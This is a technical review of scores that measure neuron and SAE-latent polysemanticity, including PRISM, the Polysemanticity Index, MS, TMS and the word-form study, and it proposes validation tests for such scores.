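The score also depends on whether the descriptions are accurate. To check this, the study had a language model write new texts for each description and measured how often they activated the neuron more than control texts did. This AUROC is 0.5 for a useless description. The study examined about 60 neurons or SAE latents in each of four settings:

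| | Average AUROC of the descriptions | Similarity of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.65 | Above that of random descriptions |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | Often close to that of random descriptions |
| SAE latents in GPT-2 Small | 0.51 | Above that of random descriptions |
| SAE latents in Gemma 2 | 0.43 | The highest of the four |

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* interprets the low similarity in Llama as evidence that its neurons respond to more diverse concepts. But the descriptions of these neurons were barely better than useless on average, and inaccurate descriptions could differ from one another even if the neuron responded to only one concept. The Gemma latents look the most monosemantic, but texts written from their descriptions activated them less than control texts did. Their descriptions may be similar because they are generic. In both cases,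 the similarity score may depend more on the language model that wrote the descriptions than on the neurons.

The comparison with human judgement is also very limited, because it covers six neurons or latents and one rater. The rater, one of the study's co-authors, had not seen the generated descriptions. They labelled the clusters of each neuron or latent and rated how polysemantic it seemed. Their ratings correlated highly with the scores.

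### Combining separation, class alignment and names

The Polysemanticity Index, which Gupta and Kumar introduced in August 2025, is the product of three calibrated measurements of the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most. They tested it on layer3 and layer4, the last two blocks of ResNet-50. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for distinguishing real layer4 neurons from the baseline.

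| Component | Calculation | Null baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster separation | Silhouette score of the best division into two to five clusters | The embeddings after a random rotation | 1.000 |
| Class alignment | Normalised mutual information between clusters and image labels | Cluster labels in random order | 0.934 |
| Nameability | Gap between each cluster's best and second-best text match, averaged over clusters | Unrelated or shuffled text | 0.874 |
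| Product of all three | | | 0.987 |

Each patch is scored by comparing its average distance to its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*. The patch's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so a patch with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6. The silhouette score is the average over all patches.

The three measurements have different scales, and all of them can exceed zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore subtract the average of 20 baseline values from each measurement and divide the difference by the standard deviation of those baseline values. A logistic function then converts the result to a calibrated value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the measurement equals the baseline average.

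They chose to multiply the three components so that a neuron needs good evidence on all of them, but, as in the earlier example, strong results on two can make up for a failure on the third. Calibrated values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 give almost the same index as three values of 0.74. The first neuron is about 2.9 standard deviations above the baseline on two components and slightly below it on the third, while the second neuron is only about one standard deviation above it on each.

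The index measures how cleanly a neuron splits into a few nameable parts, so a low score does not mean that the neuron is monosemantic. Channel 1680, one of the paper's examples, has patches that split 54% to 46% between column-like structures and foliage, and it scores high. Channel 1721 responds to dog faces and scores lower, as it should. But a neuron that responds to ten unrelated things might also score low, because it would have no clear clusters to name. Gupta and Kumar suggest using the index to choose neurons for PURE, a method that separates the circuits feeding a neuron.

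The class-alignment component disadvantages features that occur in many classes. In the extreme case where each of the 50 patches comes from a different class, shuffling the cluster labels leaves the mutual information unchanged, so the calibrated value is 0.5 however clean the clusters are. This may contribute to the index's main finding, that neurons in layer4 are more polysemantic than those in layer3. Gupta and Kumar report that the top-scoring layer3 neurons respond to textures and patterns that occur across many classes, while those in layer4 respond more often to whole objects or their parts. The other two components also distinguish real neurons from the baseline less well in layer3 than in layer4, so class alignment cannot be the whole explanation.

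Nameability has a different weakness. The researchers combined 267 concepts with six templates to make 1,602 text prompts. If each prompt counts separately, as the formula implies, the two best matches for a cluster of dogs might be "a photo of a dog" and another wording with "dog", and the gap between them would be small even though the cluster has an obvious name. The formula also doesn't compare the names of different clusters, so two clusters with the same name can both contribute a large gap.

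### How stable the index is

The index's rankings appear sensitive to the number of patches used, although Gupta and Kumar describe them as robust to reasonable changes in the settings. The rank correlation between the index with 50 patches and the index with 40 was about 0.42, even though the top 40 patches are all among the top 50. Between 50 patches and 10, it was 0.21. If the scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.42 would mean that about 64% of pairs of neurons kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. A researcher who used the index to select neurons could get a substantially different list by using 40 patches instead of 50.

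The correlation barely improved between 30 patches (0.41) and 40, which suggests that something besides the choice of patches causes variation. The clustering may start from random positions, and the baselines are random samples. Running the index twice on the same 50 patches would show how much of the instability comes from this randomness.

Nameability was even less stable. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated it with a different text encoder for 200 neurons, the rank correlation with the original values was 0.21. They conclude that semantic distinctness depends on the model used to measure it.

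The figures for how well the index separates neurons from the baseline also conflict. The AUROC is 0.987 for layer4 in the results table and about 0.99 in the introduction, but 0.599 in the running text. The 0.599 is probably a typing or conversion error, because it is described as impressive in the same sentence.

To test whether the clusters matter to the neuron, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same cluster increased the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster reduced it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. However, if a neuron responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with foliage should leave its activation high. The neuron could respond more weakly to the second cluster, or respond to foliage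 only in suitable surroundings. Either way, the result is stronger evidence that the clusters differ than that each activates the neuron independently.

Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that combining three measurements loses detail, and they recommend looking at the calibrated components. That is good advice for class alignment and nameability, but cluster separation has another problem.

### A baseline that leaves the clusters intact

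A silhouette score needs a baseline because it can be high even when the data have no clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line and split in the middle, their average silhouette score is 0.63, although there is no gap between the halves. *K*-means makes such a split in any data, and the index doesn't test whether the data form a single cluster.

As a baseline for cluster separation, Gupta and Kumar apply a random rotation to all 50 embeddings of a neuron and recalculate the silhouette score. They say the rotation destroys the geometric structure. The following argument is not in their paper but requires only the formulas they give.

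Write the embeddings as *z*₁ to *z*₅₀ and the rotation as a matrix *R*. The dot product of two rotated embeddings is

(*R* *z*ᵢ) · (*R* *z*ⱼ) = *z*ᵢᵀ *R*ᵀ *R* *z*ⱼ = *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ

because *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity matrix for any rotation. Every embedding also keeps its length, so every cosine similarity stays the same. The silhouette score depends only on these similarities and on the division into clusters. Any division of the original embeddings therefore has exactly the same score after the rotation, and the best division is still the best.

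If the clustering finds that division every time, all 20 baseline values equal the neuron's own score, so the difference from their average is 0 and the calibrated value is 0.5, whether the neuron has two perfect clusters or none. If the clustering sometimes finds a different division, the baseline values vary a little and the calibrated value varies randomly, but it still doesn't measure how well separated the clusters are. In both cases, cluster separation would add only a constant or noise to the index, and the ranking of neurons would depend on the other two components.

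A baseline of this kind should give an AUROC of about 0.5 for cluster separation, yet Gupta and Kumar report 1.000, so their code may not do what the paper describes. Perhaps it rotates each embedding separately, which would destroy both the clusters and the similarity that any two photographs share. Almost any set of real photographs, even 50 patches chosen at random, might then look more clustered than the baseline. Comparing a neuron's patches with random patches from the same dataset would be a more demanding test.

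No revised version or published reply seems to address this point. In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar have since proposed a different measure, the Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index. It fits a statistical model that estimates the number of components from the data, then weights that number by how far apart the components are. On an artificial benchmark, its rank correlation with the correct answer was 0.755, and it did better than seven alternatives. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, where a mathematical analysis provides an independent answer, the correlation was only 0.255. That is too high to be chance, but under the same normality assumption, the index would put only about 59% of pairs of neurons in the right order. Because the index combines the number of components with their separation, a neuron with a few distinct components may score the same as one with many overlapping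 components.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

All of these scores except perhaps the newest index omit moderate activations, so they can miss a feature that accounts for much of a neuron's activity. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of lipstick and 1,000 of wild boars, and a neuron's activations are normally distributed with a mean of 10 for lipstick, a mean of 5 for boars, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. The top 50 images would have activations above about 13.3, which only about one boar image in 60,000 would reach. The top 50 will therefore almost certainly all be lipstick, even though boars contribute a third of the neuron's total activation.

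Using more of the top images to score a neuron helps only slowly. If a neuron is active on 50,000 input positions, mostly weakly, and its activations are exponentially distributed, the top 50 positions contribute about 0.8% of its total activation and the top 500 contribute about 5.6%. The share in a real neuron depends on its activation distribution, but moderate activations would make up most of the total in any neuron with a similar distribution.

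Foote partly allows for this by keeping the first 100 examples that reach at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, instead of the strongest 100. A 75% threshold would still exclude nearly all the boars. Foote also cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that a neuron's top examples can suggest a simple explanation while examples with lower activations show many other behaviours.

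Rare behaviours are easy to miss even when they produce strong activations. Foote found a neuron in GPT-2 whose main behaviour outnumbered another by almost 50 to 1 among the examples that activated it strongly. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 such examples would miss the rarer behaviour about two times in three, and a sample of 100 would miss it about one time in seven, and clustering the sample could not then reveal it.

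There are still reasons to concentrate on strong activations. Weak ones may be interference from overlapping features, and counting them would make a neuron seem to respond to features it does not represent. They are also harder to describe. In GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on excerpts from the top quarter of the activation range, but between 0.69 and 0.74 on those from the lower three quarters. Descriptions taken at random from other neurons scored 0.65.

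That comparison is somewhat biased against the weaker activations. The test gives higher scores to descriptions of whatever activates the neuron most, so an accurate description of a feature that activates it moderately would get a lower AUROC. Scoring each range of activation separately would show whether the same concepts appear throughout, or whether the neuron has one clear concept at its highest activations and others at lower ones.

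## Testing whether a score measures what its name says

The faults in the scores described so far have a few recurring causes, which a researcher can check for before relying on a score. The table lists six tests in a workable order. The early ones take little effort and can rule a score out, while the last usually requires changing the network's activations.

| Test | What to do | What failure looks like |
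|---|---|---|
| 1. Null baseline | Compute the score on data that lack the named property but are otherwise the same | The score stays about as high |
| 2. Rival explanations | Vary the property and its likeliest rival separately | The score changes with the rival |
| 3. Stability | Change the sample, the settings and any second model | Units change places, or all scores shift together |
| 4. Agreement | Compare the score with others of the same name, on the same units | The scores disagree, or agree only because they share a flaw |
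| 5. Change of basis | Describe the layer in other coordinates without changing what the network computes | A score for the layer's information changes |
| 6. Outcome | Predict something that is not part of the score's formula, such as the effect of removing a unit | There is no relationship, or it runs the wrong way |

### Removing the property and nothing else

A null baseline can remove too little structure. For example, the random rotation in the Polysemanticity Index preserves the clusters it should destroy. A baseline can also remove so much structure that almost any score would pass the test.

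A common interpretability score for SAE latents shows why a good baseline is useful but hard to choose. The score measures how well a model can predict which inputs activate a latent, using a description that a language model wrote from other inputs that activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed this score for SAEs trained on the Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), though the random versions did worse in small models. The score fell to about chance when the researchers instead gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so using only that baseline would have led them to conclude that the score works.

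If latents from a network with random weights also score high, a high score is not evidence that a network learned the feature, though it may still measure how easy a latent is to describe. Random weights remove everything the network has learned, but the text still contains recurring words, and a latent that is active on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks were mostly tied to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. To test whether a score measures monosemanticity, researchers could add together the activations of two unrelated latents and check that the score falls.

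Scores that use concept labels can better distinguish a trained network from a random one. In a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, *SAEBench* (2025) reports that most of these scores clearly separated the two, while the description-based score was only slightly higher for the trained network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the network. They report that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for trained SAEs) and on editing facts through latents (0.73 against 0.72). But the closest matches come from a baseline whose latent directions could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. This limit is loose enough that a latent starting nearly at right angles to a feature can turn to reach a cosine of about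 0.6 with it. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, below the 0.72 to 0.74 of trained SAEs. However, sparse probing, which tests how well single latents predict concepts such as sentiment, did not separate trained directions from fixed random ones. At one setting, both scored 0.70.

A baseline can also show how much of a score comes from something other than the named property. The MonoSemanticity Score (MS), which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with a second model's embeddings and weighted by the product of the latent's activations on the two images. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated MS for SAEs trained on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two datasets that summarise a year of satellite data for each ten-metre pixel of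 land. A latent that was equally active everywhere would score 0.262. On AlphaEarth, SAEs with fixed random directions averaged 0.437, and trained ones averaged 0.463 to 0.472. The random directions therefore achieved 83–87% of the trained SAEs' gain over the uniform level, compared with 64–66% on Tessera. Training raises MS, but most of the score comes from sparse activity alone.

Another score did worse. For each latent that matches at least one group of mapped concepts, it adds 1 divided by the number of groups the latent matches. An SAE with fixed random directions scored higher (167) than a trained one (149). The score also rose from 16 to 133 when an untrained random dictionary grew from 64 to 1,024 latents. Benson and colleagues decided not to use it.

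A researcher can damage a property by a known amount instead of removing it completely. Oikarinen and colleagues tested explanation metrics by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. When they added false labels, AUROC fell for only 59% of real neurons, and the share of top-activating inputs with the concept never fell.

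Most of these failures occur because the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 1,000 inputs in a million that contain its concept. If 1,000 other inputs are wrongly labeled as containing the concept, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. AUROC falls only to 0.9995, because the false labels cover just 0.1% of the inputs on which the neuron is inactive.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the metric. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs at random, correlation passed the test because adding false labels lowered it for 99.9% of neurons. When they used 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60%. In the example above, fewer than one in 20 of these mixed samples would contain a false label. Earlier work used this kind of mixed sampling to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2.

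### Word form and meaning: a worked case

To test whether neurons that respond to both senses of "bank" are simply responding to the word, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa, uses a two-by-two design. They selected 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then paired sentences in four ways:

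| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" refers to money in both sentences | "Bank" refers to money in one and a river in the other |
| Different words | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the neurons' activations at the chosen words. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than synonyms did. If the neurons mainly represented meaning, synonyms should have produced the more similar activations. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for two senses of one word and 0.076 for synonyms.

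Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the result as a lexical contribution ratio:

*R* = (same word, different meaning − different words, same meaning) ÷ (both same − both different)

In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Suppose a shared word adds *L* to the similarity and a shared meaning independently adds *M*. Then *R* = (*L* − *M*)/(*L* + *M*), which is 0 when the two contribute equally. The share of the similarity that comes from word form is *L*/(*L* + *M*), or (1 + *R*)/2, rather than *R* itself. This share falls from 87% to about 65%, so word form still contributes more than meaning in the last layer.

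The comparison slightly favours word form, because two uses of "bank" share exactly the same word, while synonyms share a meaning only approximately. However, a version of the ratio without synonyms changed similarly across layers. The result also held for 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, where *R* in GPT-2 fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

One control is less convincing. Each model assigns a fixed vector to every token before any processing, and in GPT-2 *R* is already 0.713 for these vectors. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the neurons do not merely inherit the effect, because *R* is higher in the first layer. But in GPT-2 it rises only to 0.735 in that layer and is below 0.713 in all later ones. In BERT and ELECTRA, *R* is lower than in the vectors from the first layer on. These figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the network starts with the word and gradually adds information about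 its meaning.

### Flagged neurons and SAE latents

Ait Hou and Hwa found that, for neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. They point out that the result applies only to inputs with ambiguous words. About 60% of all the sentence pairs in their design share a word, so if the 57% comes from the same pairs, it is no higher than chance.

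The problem extends to SAEs. Of the latents active for an ambiguous word, 18 to 36% blended its senses, meaning they were active for both senses and their mean activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. In GPT-2, this share was about the same in a dictionary of 128,000 latents as in one of 32,000.

But a latent can blend two senses of a word without responding to the word itself. One latent blended the senses of 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes word form, but a latent active on nearly half of all inputs identifies no particular word. The 18 to 36% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of latents that represent word form.

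Their evidence on neurons is stronger. Without using sense labels, they looked for neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to others. In GPT-2, 67% of these neurons were "sense-blind", meaning they barely distinguished the word's two senses. Only 0.1% were "sense-selective", with mean activations for the two senses more than two standard deviations apart.

### What happened when they removed the neurons

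To test whether the distinction has causal consequences, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected neurons in GPT-2 with their average values and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts text worse. They used 53 words and groups of 142 neurons.

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
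| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons selective for sense B made predictions much worse for that sense and hardly affected the other. The result for sense A is weaker, because removing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more than removing the neurons selective for sense A, though in the opposite direction. The difference between selective and other neurons is also smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as removing the same number of sense-blind or random ones. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, the factor was only 1.2 to 2.1.

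### Why the correction changes so few neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa also propose a correction for neurons that are among the strongest detectors of a word form. They lower each such neuron's polysemanticity score by *R* for that layer times the layer's average score. This reclassifies only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average over all layers.

One reason is that the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, about 1.6% of the neurons in a layer, and leaves all other scores unchanged. Ait Hou and Hwa chose this limit to avoid mistakes and call the result a conservative lower bound. Another reason is that a neuron with a very high score can stay above the cutoff even after the subtraction.

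The small percentage does not contradict the 57%, because one is a percentage of neurons and the other is a percentage of pairs of inputs. For example, a neuron might respond to "bank" in both senses and to "lipstick". Most of its activating pairs could share the word "bank", but the neuron would still be polysemantic after a perfect correction.

Removing directions from the activations had a larger effect. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed 20 directions associated with word form in GPT-2, the difference between same-word pairs and synonyms fell from 0.119 to 0.047. Removing 50 reversed the difference. For the removal of 20, the same table lists a rise of 0.019 for same-word pairs and a fall of 0.054 for synonyms, which would widen the difference. The figures agree if both signs are reversed, so this may be a typing error.

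Ait Hou and Hwa concede that sense-blind neurons may be useful, probably by representing a word before the network resolves its meaning. They claim only that such neurons should not count as evidence of superposition. The design supports that claim but does not show how much superposition remains once word form is accounted for.

### Changing the encoder and comparing scores

MS depends heavily on the encoder, the second model that embeds the images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) compared three encoders on the same photographs. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. MS was highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE had been trained on.

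Much of this difference is probably an offset between the encoders. A latent equally active on every image would score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. Subtracting each encoder's score for such a latent, as Benson and colleagues do, would remove the offset.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). For each pair of images that activate a latent, they count the latents active on both images and divide by the number active on either. A latent's TMS is the average of this ratio over its pairs. The score hardly depends on how many pairs are sampled. For one SAE, the average TMS was 0.084 whether they sampled up to 50 pairs per latent or up to 5,000.

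TMS depends on how many latents are active at once. If ten latents are active on each image, two images that share only the scored latent have an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.05. If 64 are active, the overlap is 1/127, or about 0.008. SAEs with fewer active latents therefore have a higher minimum TMS. TMS can also be low for a latent with one clear meaning. For example, a latent for the colour red might be active on images of fire engines, lipsticks and strawberries, which share few other latents.

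Rank correlations between TMS and MS ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the SAE and the underlying model. At the low end, the two scores clearly measure different things under one name, as selectivity scores did in AlexNet. Even the high correlations are limited evidence that the scores measure what their name says, because both are higher for latents whose activating images resemble one another, so both could be too low for the latent for red. Agreement between scores is more informative when they use different kinds of data, such as labels and interventions.

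### Describing the same layer in other coordinates

The numbers that describe a layer's activations depend partly on a choice of coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer with activations *h*, followed by a linear layer with weights *W*. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix *A* and the weights by its inverse, the output stays the same:

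(*W* *A*⁻¹)(*A* *h*) = *W* *h*

In a small network that classified handwritten digits, Cain made such a change without altering any prediction. The cosine similarity between two inputs' activations still changed by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members) of 0.72. Cain takes this to mean that about 28% of the neighbours changed, but two sets of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so the share that changed is closer to 16%.

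Scores for feature directions can change in the same way. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a fractional dimensionality of 1. An invertible linear map can keep the first fixed and move the second to (1, 1). The first feature's fractional dimensionality then drops to 0.5, although a linear layer can still recover both features perfectly.

| Quantity | Survives a rotation | Survives any invertible change |
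|---|---|---|
| Whether a linear layer can separate two classes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of dimensions that a set of features occupies | Yes | Yes |
| The alternative capacity of Scherlis and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Cosines, fractional dimensionality and neighbor crowding | Yes | No |
| Number of features that a neuron responds to | No | No |

Cain recommends either using quantities that stay the same under such changes or fixing the coordinates by an explicit rule. One rule is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Cosines calculated after whitening are the same whichever coordinates we start from.

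This argument covers only the linear step after the activations, so it does not show that neurons are arbitrary. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and rotating its inputs changes the result. For example, if two neurons receive (1, −1), the ReLU outputs (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

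The next layer can compensate exactly for reordering ReLU neurons or multiplying their inputs by positive constants, but generally not for rotating them. The neurons are therefore real units of the computation, even if each one mixes several features. A score for how many features a neuron responds to should change under rotation, because the rotated coordinates are no longer the network's neurons. This change is a failure only if someone uses the score to describe the information in the whole layer.

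### Predicting an outcome

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether MS and TMS predict how well an SAE isolates a class. For each SAE, they trained a classifier on the latents, set the latents with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. The table shows the correlation between each SAE's average score and the drop in accuracy from zeroing one latent, across 18 SAEs per model.

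| Model the SAEs were trained on | TMS | MS |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

These correlations are strong, but the SAEs differ in how many latents are active at once. When only ten are active, removing one probably loses more information, and the minimum possible TMS is also higher. The number of active latents could therefore produce much of the correlation for TMS, even if the score did not measure monosemanticity. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would test this. The result also concerns averages for whole SAEs, so it does not show that latents with higher scores are better ones to remove.

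The sense labels from the word-form study had a smaller but more specific practical benefit. When Ait Hou and Hwa edited a model's predictions for one sense of a word, restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the edit's selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540 (*p* = 0.002).

Researchers should state which direction they expect before running such a test, because a score can predict an outcome in the opposite direction, as neighbor crowding did for stability.

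### Which tests matter for which purpose

Few scores will pass all six tests, and most uses do not require it.

| Purpose | Tests that matter most | A fault that may do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking units in one layer | Stability of the order, rival explanations | A constant added to every score |
| Screening for units to inspect | Null baseline at the cutoff, outcome for the selected units | Wrong order among units far from the cutoff |
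| Comparing models | Null baseline for each model, stability across settings, change of basis | Random errors that average out |
| Training target | Rival explanations, agreement and outcome, all repeated after training | An arbitrary scale |
| Explaining one neuron | Rival explanations and interventions for that neuron | Values that are not comparable between models |

If one encoder adds the same offset to every latent's MS, the ranking of the latents stays the same. But if a researcher scores one model with CLIP and another with DINOv3, the offset could be larger than any real difference between the models.

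How accurate a screening score needs to be depends on what the researcher does with the latents it selects. Suppose 1% of 10,000 latents are faulty, and a cutoff selects 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the rest. It selects 1,070 latents, of which 80 are faulty. A researcher who inspects these by hand would find faulty latents about seven times as often as by inspecting latents at random, but deleting all 1,070 would remove 990 good ones.

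A score used as a training target needs the most demanding tests, because training can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. An SAE could increase its TMS by activating fewer latents, and the score that Benson and colleagues rejected rises just because a dictionary gets wider. A score that works on ordinary networks may therefore stop working once training optimises it. After training, researchers need to check the result with a different score and, ideally, an intervention.

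Averages over thousands of other neurons are of little use for explaining a single neuron. If the neuron responds to "bank", for example, a researcher can test it on both senses of the word and on several synonyms, then replace its activation with its average value and see which of the model's predictions change.

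## Reporting several numbers instead of one

A profile describes one unit, or one pair of features, with several separate numbers. For example, a neuron's recall and false-alarm rate form a small profile when they are reported separately instead of combined into informedness. Researchers have recently proposed profiles for pairs of features, single features and neurons.

### Overlap, frequency and strength

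Suppose two SAE latents are active on the same input with activations *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, and their directions *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ have length 1. The squared length of their combined contribution to the SAE's reconstruction is

|*z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ|² = *z*ᵢ² + *z*ⱼ² + 2*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ(*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

The first two terms are what each latent would contribute alone. The last term is zero unless the directions overlap and both latents are active. Costa and Tolooshams average *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ(*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ) over all inputs and call the result the pair's effective interference. It is the product of three quantities:

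effective interference = overlap × co-activation frequency × magnitude

Overlap is the cosine between the two directions, co-activation frequency is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and magnitude is the mean product of their activations on those inputs. The table gives worked examples for three invented pairs.

| Overlap | Co-activation frequency | Magnitude | Effective interference |
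|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same effective interference, but the first interacts weakly on one input in ten, while the second interacts a hundred times as strongly on one input in a thousand. A researcher who tests 100 random inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing the second pair interact. The last pair would look the most entangled if we compared only directions, but its latents never interact because they are never active together.

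Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend keeping the three factors separate, as a profile of the pair. The product of the factors still has one advantage over a cosine, since it includes how strongly the SAE uses each direction. Doubling the length of a direction and halving its latent's activations leaves the product unchanged, as it should, because the reconstruction stays the same.

### Interactions that cancel

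If activations are never negative, effective interference is positive (constructive) when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees and negative (destructive) when it is greater. Constructive pairs make the reconstruction longer than it would be if the directions were orthogonal, and destructive pairs make it shorter. The sign doesn't indicate whether the reconstruction is accurate, because a longer reconstruction is better only if the original activation was also long.

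Adding up the contributions of all pairs of latents in a dictionary gives a net figure, which can hide most of the interaction because constructive and destructive pairs cancel. Suppose the constructive pairs in one SAE contribute 31% of the reconstruction's average squared length and the destructive pairs subtract 30%. In another SAE, the constructive pairs contribute 1% and there are no destructive pairs. Both SAEs have a net figure of 1%, although the latents in the second hardly interact.

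Something similar happens in trained SAEs. Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on a middle layer of the language model Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active at a time. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. In the most constrained version, the two vectors were identical, and large constructive and destructive parts mostly cancelled. When the SAE could learn the two vectors separately, the two parts together made up roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, and the net figure was about 15–25%. At the midpoints of these ranges, constructive pairs added about 32% and destructive pairs removed about 12%.

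The experiments also show that tracking overlap alone can mislead a researcher into concluding that interference is getting worse. During training, the total squared overlap between directions rose, while total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. The constrained SAEs moved apart the directions they used together and let the others overlap.

However, effective interference describes how two latents' contributions combine in the reconstruction, rather than how much one feature disturbs the reading of another. In the SAEs with separate encoder and decoder vectors, many pairs of latents that were often or strongly active together had overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder vector of one latent hardly responded to the decoder direction of the other. Such a pair has high effective interference, although neither latent disturbs the reading of the other much. To measure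 that disturbance, a researcher needs the product of one latent's encoder vector and the other's decoder vector, which can change depending on which latent supplies the encoder vector.

The measure also changes when an SAE splits a feature, as Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge. In an extreme case, an SAE might split one latent with an activation of 1 into two identical latents, each with an activation of 0.5. The reconstruction is the same, with a squared length of 1. But each latent alone now contributes 0.25, so the remaining 0.5 counts as constructive interference, even though the layer hasn't changed.

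### Where a feature lies within a layer

Effective interference describes one pair of features at a time, while the spectral measure that Ivanov and colleagues introduced describes how one feature relates to all the others. This measure uses only the feature directions, so it does not depend on which features occur together.

Their example is a layer with three dimensions and five features. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis:

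| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Rock | (0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| Paper | (0.5, −0.87, 0) |
| Scissors | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Heads | (0, 0, 1) |
| Tails | (0, 0, −1) |

The calculation starts from a matrix called the frame operator, *F* = *WW*ᵀ, where the columns of *W* are the feature vectors. For any direction of length 1, *F* gives the sum of the features' squared components along that direction. Along the first axis, this sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. It is the same along every other direction in the plane, because the triangle's features are evenly spaced. Along the third axis, it is 1 + 1 = 2.

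An eigenspace of *F* is a set of directions that *F* only stretches, all by the same factor, which is the eigenvalue. This layer has two eigenspaces. The hand-game plane has an eigenvalue of 1.5, and the coin axis has an eigenvalue of 2. A feature's spectral measure lists the share of the feature's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. The squared length of rock lies entirely in the plane, and that of heads lies entirely on the axis.

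Comparing every pair of features could also reveal the two groups, but they are hard to see in a table of thousands of features in arbitrary order. The order of the features doesn't affect *F*, because *F* is a sum over them. Rotating the whole layer changes the entries of *F* but not its eigenvalues or any feature's shares.

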